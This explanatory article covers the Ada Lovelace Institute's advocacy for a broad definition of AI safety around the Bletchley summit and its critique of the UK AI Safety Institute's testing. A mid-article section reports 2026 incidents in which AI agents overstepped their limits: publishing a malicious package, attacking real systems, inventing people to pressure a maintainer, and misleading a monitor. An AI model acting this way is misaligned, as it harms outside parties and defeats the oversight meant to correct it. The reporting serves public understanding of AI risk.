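# The Ada Lovelace Institute on frontier AI safety and the UK AI Safety Institute

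## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and what did it do around the Bletchley Park summit?

The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada for short) is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set it up in early 2018. According to Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics*, the foundation earmarked £5 million over five years and cited the row over Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data as an example of the questions it wanted the institute to anticipate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About* page lists eight bodies that worked with the foundation on the launch: three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), two funders (Luminate and the Wellcome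 Trust), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

The foundation is still the main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* page also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. Ada says its funding supports its independence from government, universities and the private sector. Some of the money is public, since the research council is a state funder, but the page lists no AI companies.

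Ada's mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", by which it means sharing the benefits fairly. It came to AI safety from data ethics, a field that deals mostly with systems already in use. The people who spoke for it on safety included Andrew Strait and Francine Bennett, its interim director in 2023. Bennett had earlier worked at a biotech company that used AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, and Matt Davies wrote Ada's advice on the summit.

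### The government's plans in 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and during 2023 the British government worked on AI along two tracks. On the domestic track, a white paper of March 2023 set out five principles and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, with no new AI law. The second track dealt with the most powerful systems. The government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce under the tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which many separate products run.)

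By September the government had renamed this body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The change mattered because "frontier AI" means only the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, and there is no agreed test for which models qualify. A foundation model that millions of people use through a search engine can fall outside the term as soon as a better one appears. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, called the summit's focus appropriate on the whole. Her one misgiving was the shift to "frontier AI", which she said limited the scope for regulating models already on the market.

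The summit itself took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. The government set out its aims in an introductory guide, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). There were five:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a process for international collaboration on them
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including evaluation (structured testing) of what models can do
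- a showcase of AI used for good

Within frontier AI, the government concentrated on two kinds of risk, misuse (for example, help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of human control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and job losses to other international forums and to each country's domestic policy. Yet the same guide defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic. The government and Ada therefore had similar definitions of AI safety, but they disagreed about what the two-day summit should cover.

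### July: eighteen recommendations

Ada's first substantial intervention was *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a policy briefing released on 18 July, before the government had published those aims. It made 18 recommendations to the government and the Taskforce, grouped under three tests.

- Coverage: do safeguards reach everywhere that AI is in use? Ada found gaps in recruitment, policing, education and benefits administration, among other areas. It suggested piloting an AI ombudsman to take up individual complaints, as ombudsmen already do in financial services.
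- Capability: do regulators, and the groups that hold companies to account, have the powers, money and skills they need? Ada wanted a common set of powers for regulators, including some over developers before a product reaches the public. It put the necessary funding on the scale of civil aviation or medicines regulation, which means tens of millions of pounds a year or more.
- Urgency: is the government moving fast enough on foundation models? Here Ada asked for parliamentary time for legislation, mandatory reporting by developers, and a requirement that companies notify the government when they begin a large training run.

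Ada supported the Taskforce and suggested it fund a public record of AI failures and harms, tests for the risks foundation models pose in deployment, and regular monitoring of who uses how much computing power.

Ada also warned in the briefing that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without domestic law behind them, because domestic law is what changes companies' incentives and developers' behaviour. It repeated this warning more often than any other afterwards. Britain's credibility as a host therefore depended on its rules at home, and Ada thought the government was weakening some of them. A data protection bill then before Parliament would have loosened the rules on automated decisions, which Ada called "a serious misstep".

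A difficulty with this argument is that most leading developers are American, and a British statute reaches them only where they operate or sell in Britain. Ada partly conceded this, writing that regulation would be more feasible if most major economies set the same expectations. It wanted the summit to work towards those shared expectations, starting with reporting requirements.

Two of the recommendations concerned the summit directly. Ada asked for a broad definition of safety and for a wider range of voices than governments and large companies. It also asked for formal, funded channels for civil society groups, especially those representing vulnerable people. Funding mattered because groups that run frontline services rarely have staff to spare for policy meetings, and some better-resourced groups get most of their money from large companies.

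### September: advice under five heads

The government published its five objectives on 4 September. Three days later came Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, with Ada's advice on how to make the summit succeed:

1. Aim for a broad definition of "AI safety".
2. Keep a wide variety of AI systems in scope.
3. Centre the perspectives of affected people and communities.
4. Follow concrete interim commitments with legislation.
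5. Build towards long-term solutions.

Ada's first two points are about what safety means, and the third is about who should be involved in governing AI. At Bletchley Park, breaking the Enigma cipher was a technical problem that a government could solve by gathering the best cryptographers. Davies and Birtwistle argued that governing AI is different, because its harms fall unevenly and so people disagree about which are serious. For example, deepfake pornography overwhelmingly harms women, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South. People exposed to neither harm could rank the risks in good faith and still omit both, or choose remedies that burden other people. Davies and Birtwistle therefore wanted consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of marginalised people to be included in the summit and any institution that grew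 out of it, possibly with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy. They admitted that existing models for such a role were imperfect and that many would say these models give civil society too little power.

The fourth point is a plan in stages. Many harms are best dealt with while a model is still in development, but governments have least influence at that stage because the leading developers are based in a few countries and often withhold the details of their work. Davies and Birtwistle accepted voluntary agreements as a start, building on promises that leading developers had already made to the British and American governments. They wanted the government to then swiftly make those promises binding, perhaps through contracts with the developers, and publish a roadmap to legal requirements with strong penalties. Contracts are quicker than legislation because they need no Act of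 Parliament, but a company has to agree to sign.

### October: the run-up

Places at the summit were scarce, so the government gathered wider opinion beforehand. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement records 24 events, with ministers at most of them. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, which had all helped to found Ada, hosted the four official events.

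Ada made its own case mostly outside that programme. A week before the summit, Bennett joined a panel at Chatham House, the international affairs think tank, with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and prominent voice on extreme risks. She called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow" and said that Britain should get on with equipping the regulators it already had. Bengio wanted governments to register and license the largest models and to track the computing power that goes into them. Bennett said that she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes, though they framed the risk slightly differently. Bengio gave a thumbs up over the video link when she described everyday and catastrophic risks as intertwined.

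For the week of the summit, Ada published a second briefing, *Mission critical* (2023), which compared AI with sectors that Britain already regulates, including on funding. The Taskforce had a one-off £100 million to cover 18 months. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority ran on about £140 million, the medicines regulator on £120 million and the communications regulator Ofcom on £154 million. The Taskforce's money comes to roughly £67 million a year, which is respectable for a research team examining a few companies' models but small for the job Ada had in mind, overseeing a technology used across the whole economy.

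In comments to the Science Media Centre, Birtwistle also asked governments to secure detailed commitments from industry on all AI harms, including those outside frontier AI, and to hold companies publicly to those commitments until regulation was in place.

Ada also took part in the AI Fringe, a series of public events held separately from the summit from 30 October to 3 November. The events covered topics and included people that the summit had left out. Ada was on the editorial team for the report that followed and edited its civil society chapter, which combined the views of six organisations. The six asked for public participation in AI policymaking, including in the government's new safety institute.

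### In the room

The UK Government listed Ada among the academic and civil society bodies confirmed to attend the Bletchley Park summit (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In a press release, it also singled out Ada, the Alan Turing Institute and the OECD from the organisations due to attend. In *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, on 30 October, the minister said that the Taskforce had brought in talent from civil society bodies "such as the Lovelace Institute".

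On the same day, other groups wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that the summit had shut them out. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories described a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculative risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Ada shared much of this criticism but was able to make it as a participant in the summit. It also worked with Connected by Data on the AI Fringe report.

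Despite its title, Ada's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) is dated 1 November, the first day of the summit, so the signatories were writing before governments and companies reached their agreement on testing. Seven of the twelve signatories were organisations: Ada, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five signed as individuals: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa T. Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. Most of the signatories work on present-day harms, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the statement is hard to read as one camp's attack on the other.

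The signatories asked governments to put regulation first, starting with real enforcement of laws that already applied to AI. They wanted new laws to require independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, settle who is liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They wanted any institute that might come out of the summit to study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and to be clearly independent of industry, with access to data on terms that regulators and researchers set. They also asked governments not to delay measures they already knew how to take just because more research was needed.

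They acknowledged that only "a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI had received invitations. Their views were therefore those of a limited few, they wrote, and regions outside the Global North were especially underrepresented.

### What the summit delivered

According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The fullest official record, the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), covers three other results: an international report on the state of the science, led by Bengio; an agreement that governments would test the next generation of models before release; and the launch of the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government formed AISI out of the Taskforce and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February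 2025.

The summit came closest to meeting Ada's requests on testing. The companies present agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and governments agreed to build the capacity to do it. Ada and its co-signatories had wanted a legal duty, but these commitments were voluntary, so AISI could test a model before release only if the developer gave it access.

The result was mixed on breadth. Schaake, one of the twelve signatories, chaired an official roundtable on risks to society. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day, uses the vocabulary of extreme risk in its account of the roundtable, referring to "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The government also gave AISI a wide remit on paper, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. But the joint commitments, on testing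 and on the scientific report, covered only frontier AI. The Declaration affirms that fairness, privacy and human rights need urgent attention but leaves them to other forums.

Ada got very little of what it wanted on legislation from the summit. The UK Government recorded that "multiple participants" thought voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course", and listed this among the more ambitious ideas for later summits. There was no roadmap or date for introducing one. Even the roundtable that Donelan chaired had concluded, according to the UK Government's summary, that company policies do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate.

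The summit also did not create a formal role for affected people. A critic writing in PoliticsHome complained that invitations were last-minute and that no human rights groups were in the room. The second complaint may be slightly too strong, since the attendee list includes the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, but that is an intergovernmental body and probably not the kind of group the critic meant. In its October briefing, Ada described the Climate Change Committee, which is independent of government and answers to Parliament, as an attractive model for a body that would look ahead to AI's risks, but AISI was initially set up inside the government.

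Hawes and Hall (2023) gave an outside assessment of the summit a month later in *After the Summit*. Ben Hawes is a technology policy consultant and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. They thought it reasonable to argue that the summit's core focus should have included everyday harms, and to suspect that large companies had influenced the choice of focus. They still considered the summit a success, because no other forum seemed about to organise joint work on long-term risks and they saw no clear sign that doing so had held back work on nearer-term ones. They found the complaint about who was absent from the summit harder to answer.

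Bletchley's reputation has since improved, partly by comparison with later summits. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald, called it the closest any summit had come to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements on technology companies. Ada also came to see Bletchley somewhat more favourably. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Ada criticised the Paris summit for lacking the safety commitments made at earlier summits, including Bletchley.

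## Why did Ada want "AI safety" to have a broad meaning?

Ada expected the definition of AI safety to determine which systems governments would test, study and regulate. In their advice for the summit, Davies and Birtwistle warned that a definition focused mainly on extreme risks, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control, would in practice exclude every AI system then in existence, including some that were already causing harm.

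### Four kinds of harm

Davies and Birtwistle sorted the harms from AI into four kinds. They presented this as one possible scheme among many.

- Accidental harms happen when a system fails or acts in a way that nobody anticipated. A self-driving car crashes, or software that sifts job applications discriminates against some applicants.
- Misuse harms happen when people use AI maliciously, for example to generate misinformation with ChatGPT.
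- Supply chain harms come from the making of AI, and include poor labour practices, environmental damage and improper use of personal data.
- Structural harms happen when AI changes social, political or economic systems, for example by concentrating a market in the hands of a few companies.

Ada's definition sorts harms by cause, not severity. It includes both of the extreme risks that the government chose for Bletchley, since a biological attack with AI help is misuse and the loss of human control over a system is a kind of accident. But it gives these risks no special rank. A car crash and a global loss of control both count as accidents, and much of the disagreement about the definition is about whether that is acceptable.

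The harms under the supply chain heading are the furthest from the usual meaning of "safety". A company that trains a model on novels without permission may have wronged the novelists, but most people would sooner call that unfair or unlawful than unsafe.

### The argument and its weak points

Ada's argument has five premises:

1. "AI safety" has no established meaning.
2. In medicines, air travel and food, safety has a broad meaning.
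3. The risk from an AI system depends on where people use it as well as on its capability.
4. "Frontier" is a moving line that nobody has agreed how to measure, so it is a poor target for rules.
5. A definition built on extreme risk leaves existing systems out of scope.

The UK government had defined "AI safety" broadly and then held a narrower summit, so the term did lack a settled definition. But that alone doesn't justify a broad definition, because governments could just as easily choose a narrow one.

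The comparison with other industries only partly works. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that safety in those fields gives people confidence and protects what they value, and gave the affordability of food as an example. That is an odd example, because food safety normally means that food will not make anyone ill. Britain also separates safety from price in medicines, where one body licenses a drug and another judges whether the health service should pay for it. The comparison works much better for the range of products regulators cover. The medicines regulator is responsible for aspirin as well as gene therapies, and nobody proposes limiting it to the most powerful drugs.

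The premise about context is the best supported. The human rights organisation Liberty gives several British examples in *The harms are here* (2026). An algorithm lowered the A-level grades of pupils at schools with no history of top marks. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect in a city he had never visited. Neither system was near the frontier, and they did harm because an exam board or a police force acted on their output.

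Still, some risks clearly do grow with a model's capability. A weak model cannot help anyone break into a hospital's network, however carelessly its owner deploys it. Ada's position is consistent with this, because it claimed only that risk does not "simply grow in proportion" to capability.

Davies and Birtwistle noted that some industry figures thought no model deployed at the time counted as "frontier". By that definition, rules for frontier AI would not have applied to any model on the market, which would suit a company that wanted to avoid them.

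A fixed threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, would at least keep the definition of "frontier" from shifting. Ada relied on a similar threshold in July 2023, when it asked for companies to notify the government of large training runs, because someone has to decide what counts as large. Its criticism is therefore stronger against using "frontier" as the boundary of a whole safety regime than against placing extra duties on the biggest models. Britain has not tried either approach. In October 2026 the lawyer John Buyers told Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, that apart from laws for particular sectors and for emergencies, the country had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

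The premise about scope has held up worst. In 2023, most people who worried about catastrophe were worried about models that did not exist yet, so a definition based on extreme risk might have excluded every system in use. By late 2026, companies already run some of the models these people worry about. A narrow definition would now cover those models but still exclude the exam algorithm and the face recognition software.

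### The case for a narrow focus

Supporters of a narrow focus argue from the severity of the worst risks. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduced, quoted AISI's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. A government can correct an unfair algorithm and compensate the people it hurt, even if it does so late and badly, but a permanent loss of control has to be prevented beforehand. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that mostly studies present harms, quotes two proponents of this view, MacAskill and Moorehouse, as saying that "some solutions need to be started well in advance".

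A 2026 guest commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI goes further, calling superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities) an "unprecedented security threat" and asking the government to prohibit it. Someone who holds this view would think that a safety body neglects its job if it spends half its time on software used for hiring.

How much weight severity should get depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree widely about that. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts present harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. Supporters of a narrow focus use the same limits to argue for putting extreme risks first, so limited resources are a reason to set priorities but don't settle which ones.

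A more practical version of the staffing argument is that people who can test a new model for hacking or biological skills are rare, and have no particular talent for auditing a benefits system. It may make sense to gather them in one specialist body and leave discrimination, privacy and consumer protection to the regulators that already deal with those issues.

That division of labour only works if the other regulators do their jobs. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but no single body coordinated them, so some people would be harmed and have no means of redress. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. These findings strongly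 support Ada's view that existing harms need more attention, but they are weaker support for giving the work to AISI, because a government could instead strengthen the other regulators or create a new one. The committee's chair, the MP Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator.

The objection that is hardest for Ada to answer is that its meaning of "safety" is too broad to be useful. If safety covers car crashes, copyright, propaganda and monopoly, the word no longer helps an official decide what to do. Aviation regulators can count crashes and near misses, but no comparable measure covers all four of Ada's kinds of harm, and Davies and Birtwistle did not rank them. They wanted the people whom AI affects to help decide which harms matter most. That is a reasonable way to reach a ranking, but a body with a budget to allocate still needs one.

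### Does one agenda have to cost the other?

Davies and Birtwistle anticipated some of this and wrote that the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", because any credible safety regime would need the same basic parts: testing before release, more accountability for companies along the supply chain, and public involvement in decisions. Each part would help with several kinds of risk.

This argument is persuasive for accountability. One law requiring developers to report serious incidents can cover both a discriminatory model and a model that attacks a company's servers. Concerns about present harms and advanced AI can also share political supporters. Sobel, whose committee concentrated on present harms to human rights, is also sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the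 prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and that the government declined.

The reply is much weaker for testing. Pre-release tests for racial bias and for hacking skill need different data, different experts and separate time with the model. Laboratory tests also cannot find the harms Ada cared about most, which depend on how an employer or a police force uses the system. Each kind of work also needs funding. AlgorithmWatch reported that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. None of that money was available for studying welfare algorithms. Ministers' attention is limited too, and the government later treated the two kinds of work as alternatives when it dropped bias as a subject of AISI's work.

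So Ada was right that the two agendas can share laws and institutions. But they compete for staff and money inside those institutions, and a broad definition does not settle how much each should get.

### Are extreme risks still speculative?

In 2023 Davies and Birtwistle divided harms into those with good evidence, such as harms from biased systems, and those that were "difficult or impossible to prove". They put mass unemployment and extreme risk in the second group, and called the challenges that a narrow definition would focus on "speculative". This was a fair description at the time, but the evidence has changed since, mostly in the summer of 2026.

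In September 2026, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of secret data on a target machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

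Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points in the record with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing the task and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed a problem this severe. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the incident because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real.

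AISI had a similar experience. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, and in ten of the runs agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5. In the worst run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but wrote that such deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

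The largest incident involved OpenAI's models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

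For an AI system to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, roughly three things have to happen. The system has to act against the wishes of the people running it, it has to be capable of enormous damage, and people have to fail to stop it in time. The incidents are good evidence that AI systems do act against those wishes. They are weaker evidence on capability, since the agents broke into real systems but did nothing close to catastrophic damage. The evidence on whether people can stop them in time is mixed. AISI shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agents from succeeding.

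The conditions were also unusual, because the testers had switched off the normal safeguards and asked the models to hack something. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and it thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It still called the incidents "valuable warning shots", because more capable systems with the same faults could do far more harm.

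After these incidents, the claim that AI agents will deceive people and attack real systems without being instructed to is no longer speculative. Only the largest versions of the risk still are, and even the case for those now starts from observed behaviour. The incidents do not prove that a catastrophe is coming, and nobody can calculate its probability from them.

The incidents fit Ada's wider scheme better than its choice of adjective, since its definition of accidental harm includes systems that act in ways nobody anticipated. They also support the point about context, because an open internet connection and a nearly impossible task both contributed. But they involved a frontier model in a laboratory, the combination Ada had worried that governments would study too exclusively.

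### Ada between AI ethics and AI safety

The argument over definitions is part of a longer dispute between two groups of researchers and campaigners. People on the ethics side study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and corporate power, and many suspect talk of extinction distracts from these problems. People on the safety side study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many think other harms, however serious, are smaller. The labels are crude, and plenty of people work on both.

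Some writers on the ethics side state this suspicion bluntly. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Cigarette makers fought regulation by casting doubt on the dangers of their product, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies fight it by flooding public debate with potential future dangers. In *AI’s existential crisis* (2026), the Oxford scholars Mittelstadt and Wachter also start from companies' warnings about their own technology, and argue that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

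Ada shares the concern about corporate power, but its 2023 advice did not treat warnings of extreme risk as a marketing strategy. Davies and Birtwistle welcomed the government's investment in understanding the most advanced models. Their reason came from the ethics side: companies did much of the leading research in secret, and the public needed an independent source of knowledge. Ada still works with safety researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to the scientific report that governments agreed at Bletchley, lists Ada among its civil society reviewers.

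The AI Now Institute, an American research group that signed the civil society statement with Ada, is a closer comparison. Its executive director, Amba Kak, spoke at the summit (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). She asked "safety for whom?", much as Davies and Birtwistle had, and wanted AI to be tested in the places where people use it. She also welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile.

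Ada and AI Now differ mostly in emphasis. Kak spent nearly all of her speech on the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few companies, and said that the push for ever larger models made it worse. Ada treated market concentration as one of several structural harms and placed measures to increase competition under long-term policy. AI Now's position therefore raises a doubt about frontier testing that Ada's does not, namely that a government may make a handful of companies safer to deal with without reducing their dominance.

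Ada has responded to the 2026 incidents by asking who is responsible, which applies the ethics side's usual question to the safety side's main subject. Birtwistle told Breese in October that the summer's hacks had happened "as a result of humans developing and deploying software, regardless of intent". In his view, only the agents' developers and deployers, in this case OpenAI, could bear responsibility, because only they could have changed the outcome.

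Birtwistle's principle is a useful corrective to headlines about rogue AI, and it fits current law. For example, Breese quotes James Arnott of the law firm Pinsent Masons, who commented after a cyberattack in Australia that AI agents in Britain appear incapable of being liable for fraud. The principle is also awkward for the government, because AISI ran the agents in the July tests. AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose, and it later admitted that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. By Birtwistle's reasoning, AISI shares the responsibility with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the principle gives no way to divide it.

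Responsibility also has limits. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes that AI agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and it works well when a court can assess the damage afterwards and someone can pay. Neither condition would hold after a catastrophe. Even a careful company also needs to know how to stop a model from behaving as Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic describes this as an unsolved technical problem for the much more powerful systems to come.

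## What did Ada want AISI to test, and what became of that remit?

AISI described its methods in February 2024, three months after the government launched it at Bletchley. It then had about two dozen researchers. It planned to examine only the most advanced models, and to choose among them by signs of risk such as the computing power that went into training. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four kinds of test:

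- Automated question sets give a quick, shallow measure of what a model can do in a field such as microbiology.
- In red teaming, experts attack a model to find its faults or get round its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and what they can do with existing tools such as web search.
- Agent tests measure how well a model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser.

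AISI's tests covered four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. Early results showed that leading models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. To test for bias, AISI had a model act as a teenager's friend and recommend a career. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

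AISI acknowledged that its tests were "not comprehensive assessments", that it did not aim to call any system "safe", and that companies remained responsible for their own release decisions. Ada and AISI therefore agreed that a model could pass every test and still do harm, but they disagreed about what AISI should do about it.

### Ada's three objections

On 17 May 2024, the week before the AI summit in Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safety first?* (2024), which gave three reasons why AISI's approach could not establish that AI products were safe. Ada set out the research behind it that summer in *Under the radar?* (2024).

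For that research, Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew reviewed the literature on evaluating foundation models and interviewed 16 people. Four worked for companies that develop the models and four for independent evaluators. Ada describes the other eight as experts from academia and civil society, though its list of participants shows six academics, a consultant and someone from a government body. The list includes no group representing people affected by AI, although the study criticises evaluators for leaving such people out. With so few interviews, the study is better evidence of what specialists think than of how often tests fail. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees thought that an evaluation can show a model is unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

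The first objection is that companies can game the tests, and that the tests cover some risks badly. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that produces a score. A company can inflate its model's score by training the model on those questions, and this can happen by accident because training data includes so much of the internet. A company can also choose the tests on which its model does well. Ada compared this with Volkswagen, which admitted fitting 11 million vehicles with software to cheat emissions tests. AISI already kept its methods confidential, which is a partial remedy but also stops outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. Red teaming is harder to prepare for, but it is expensive and the results depend on who is in the team.

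Ada's findings on coverage are more complicated than its complaint. Most of the published safety and ethics tests it reviewed dealt with text, and most looked for bias or poor representation. But many of these tests had little connection with how people use AI. For example, a test for openly racist statements can miss a model that judges people by their dialect. Ada found very few direct tests of overreliance, where people trust a system more than they should.

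The second objection is that AISI could test one version of a model while the public gets another, which Ada called a "bait-and-switch". Companies surround a model with filters, instructions and tools, and their customers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour.

Changes to a model after testing affect some results more than others. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon, so a good result on safeguards can quickly go out of date. A model is less likely to lose its knowledge of virology, so a finding that it has dangerous knowledge probably holds for later versions. AISI planned to test models both before and after release, which would catch some of these changes.

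Ada's third objection, which it called perhaps the most fundamental, is that safety depends on the product, its users and its setting. A regulator assessing a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and why. A foundation model has no single purpose, so testing the model alone cannot cover what happens when people use it for a specific task.

### An example: the health app

Suppose a company builds a health-advice app on a model that has passed its laboratory tests. The model does well on medical exam questions and refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The company fine-tunes it on friendly conversations so that it sounds reassuring, and instructs it to keep its answers short.

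Late one night a father tells an app that his daughter is hot and sleepy. He doesn't mention her age, her temperature or the rash on her leg, all of which an exam question would have included. The app should have asked for more detail, but it recommends rest and fluids. He trusts it because its earlier advice was good, so he doesn't ring a doctor.

The laboratory tests did not reveal this fault because they measured something else. Researchers could look for it by giving parents realistic cases, letting them describe the symptoms in their own words, and counting how many seek urgent care when they should. They could run the same trial with parents who use a search engine or a telephone helpline. The medicines regulator, which also covers medical devices, would have to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable, and the company would have to repeat the trial after major updates.

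Testing the model would still catch part of the problem. If the model gives the wrong dose of paracetamol for a toddler, every health app that relies on it may make the same mistake.

### The remit Ada proposed

Ada wanted AISI to do much more of this second kind of testing. In *Safety first?* it proposed that AISI work with sectoral regulators, which each oversee one field such as medicines or finance. Together they would develop ways to test whether AI products are safe and effective in particular settings. Ada admitted that this work was the furthest from AISI's "existing comfort zone".

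Ada also suggested that AISI study the AI tools the government was piloting. It gave the example of AI Red Box, which helps civil servants search and summarise documents, and wanted to know how such tools affect the staff who use them. This was probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because the government controls its own pilots. Finally, Ada wanted AISI to look at the people and decisions behind AI systems, and at risks from non-frontier systems. It also thought AISI and the regulators would need new legal powers.

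Hundreds of products may use one model, and two dozen researchers could not run a trial of each, so Ada proposed that AISI help develop the methods and that regulators apply them in their own fields. That depends on regulators having the staff, and some of Ada's interviewees doubted that they did, since companies pay more. Six of the 16 interviewees also doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and thresholds, especially outside a very specific use. Three, including one of those six, thought it possible with enough research. These doubts support testing products in context, but they also suggest that results from one product may be of little help in assessing the next.

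### The case for testing the model

Scale is also the best argument for AISI's approach. When hundreds of products share a model, one test can find a danger common to all of them. The setting also hardly matters for some dangers, because a person who wants help with a pathogen will use whichever product gives it, whatever its makers intended. Ada accepted that there were "valuable tests to be done in a lab setting".

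AISI's record since then supports this argument. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A programme that studied one product at a time would probably have missed this. The pace then increased. The AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above even that trend.

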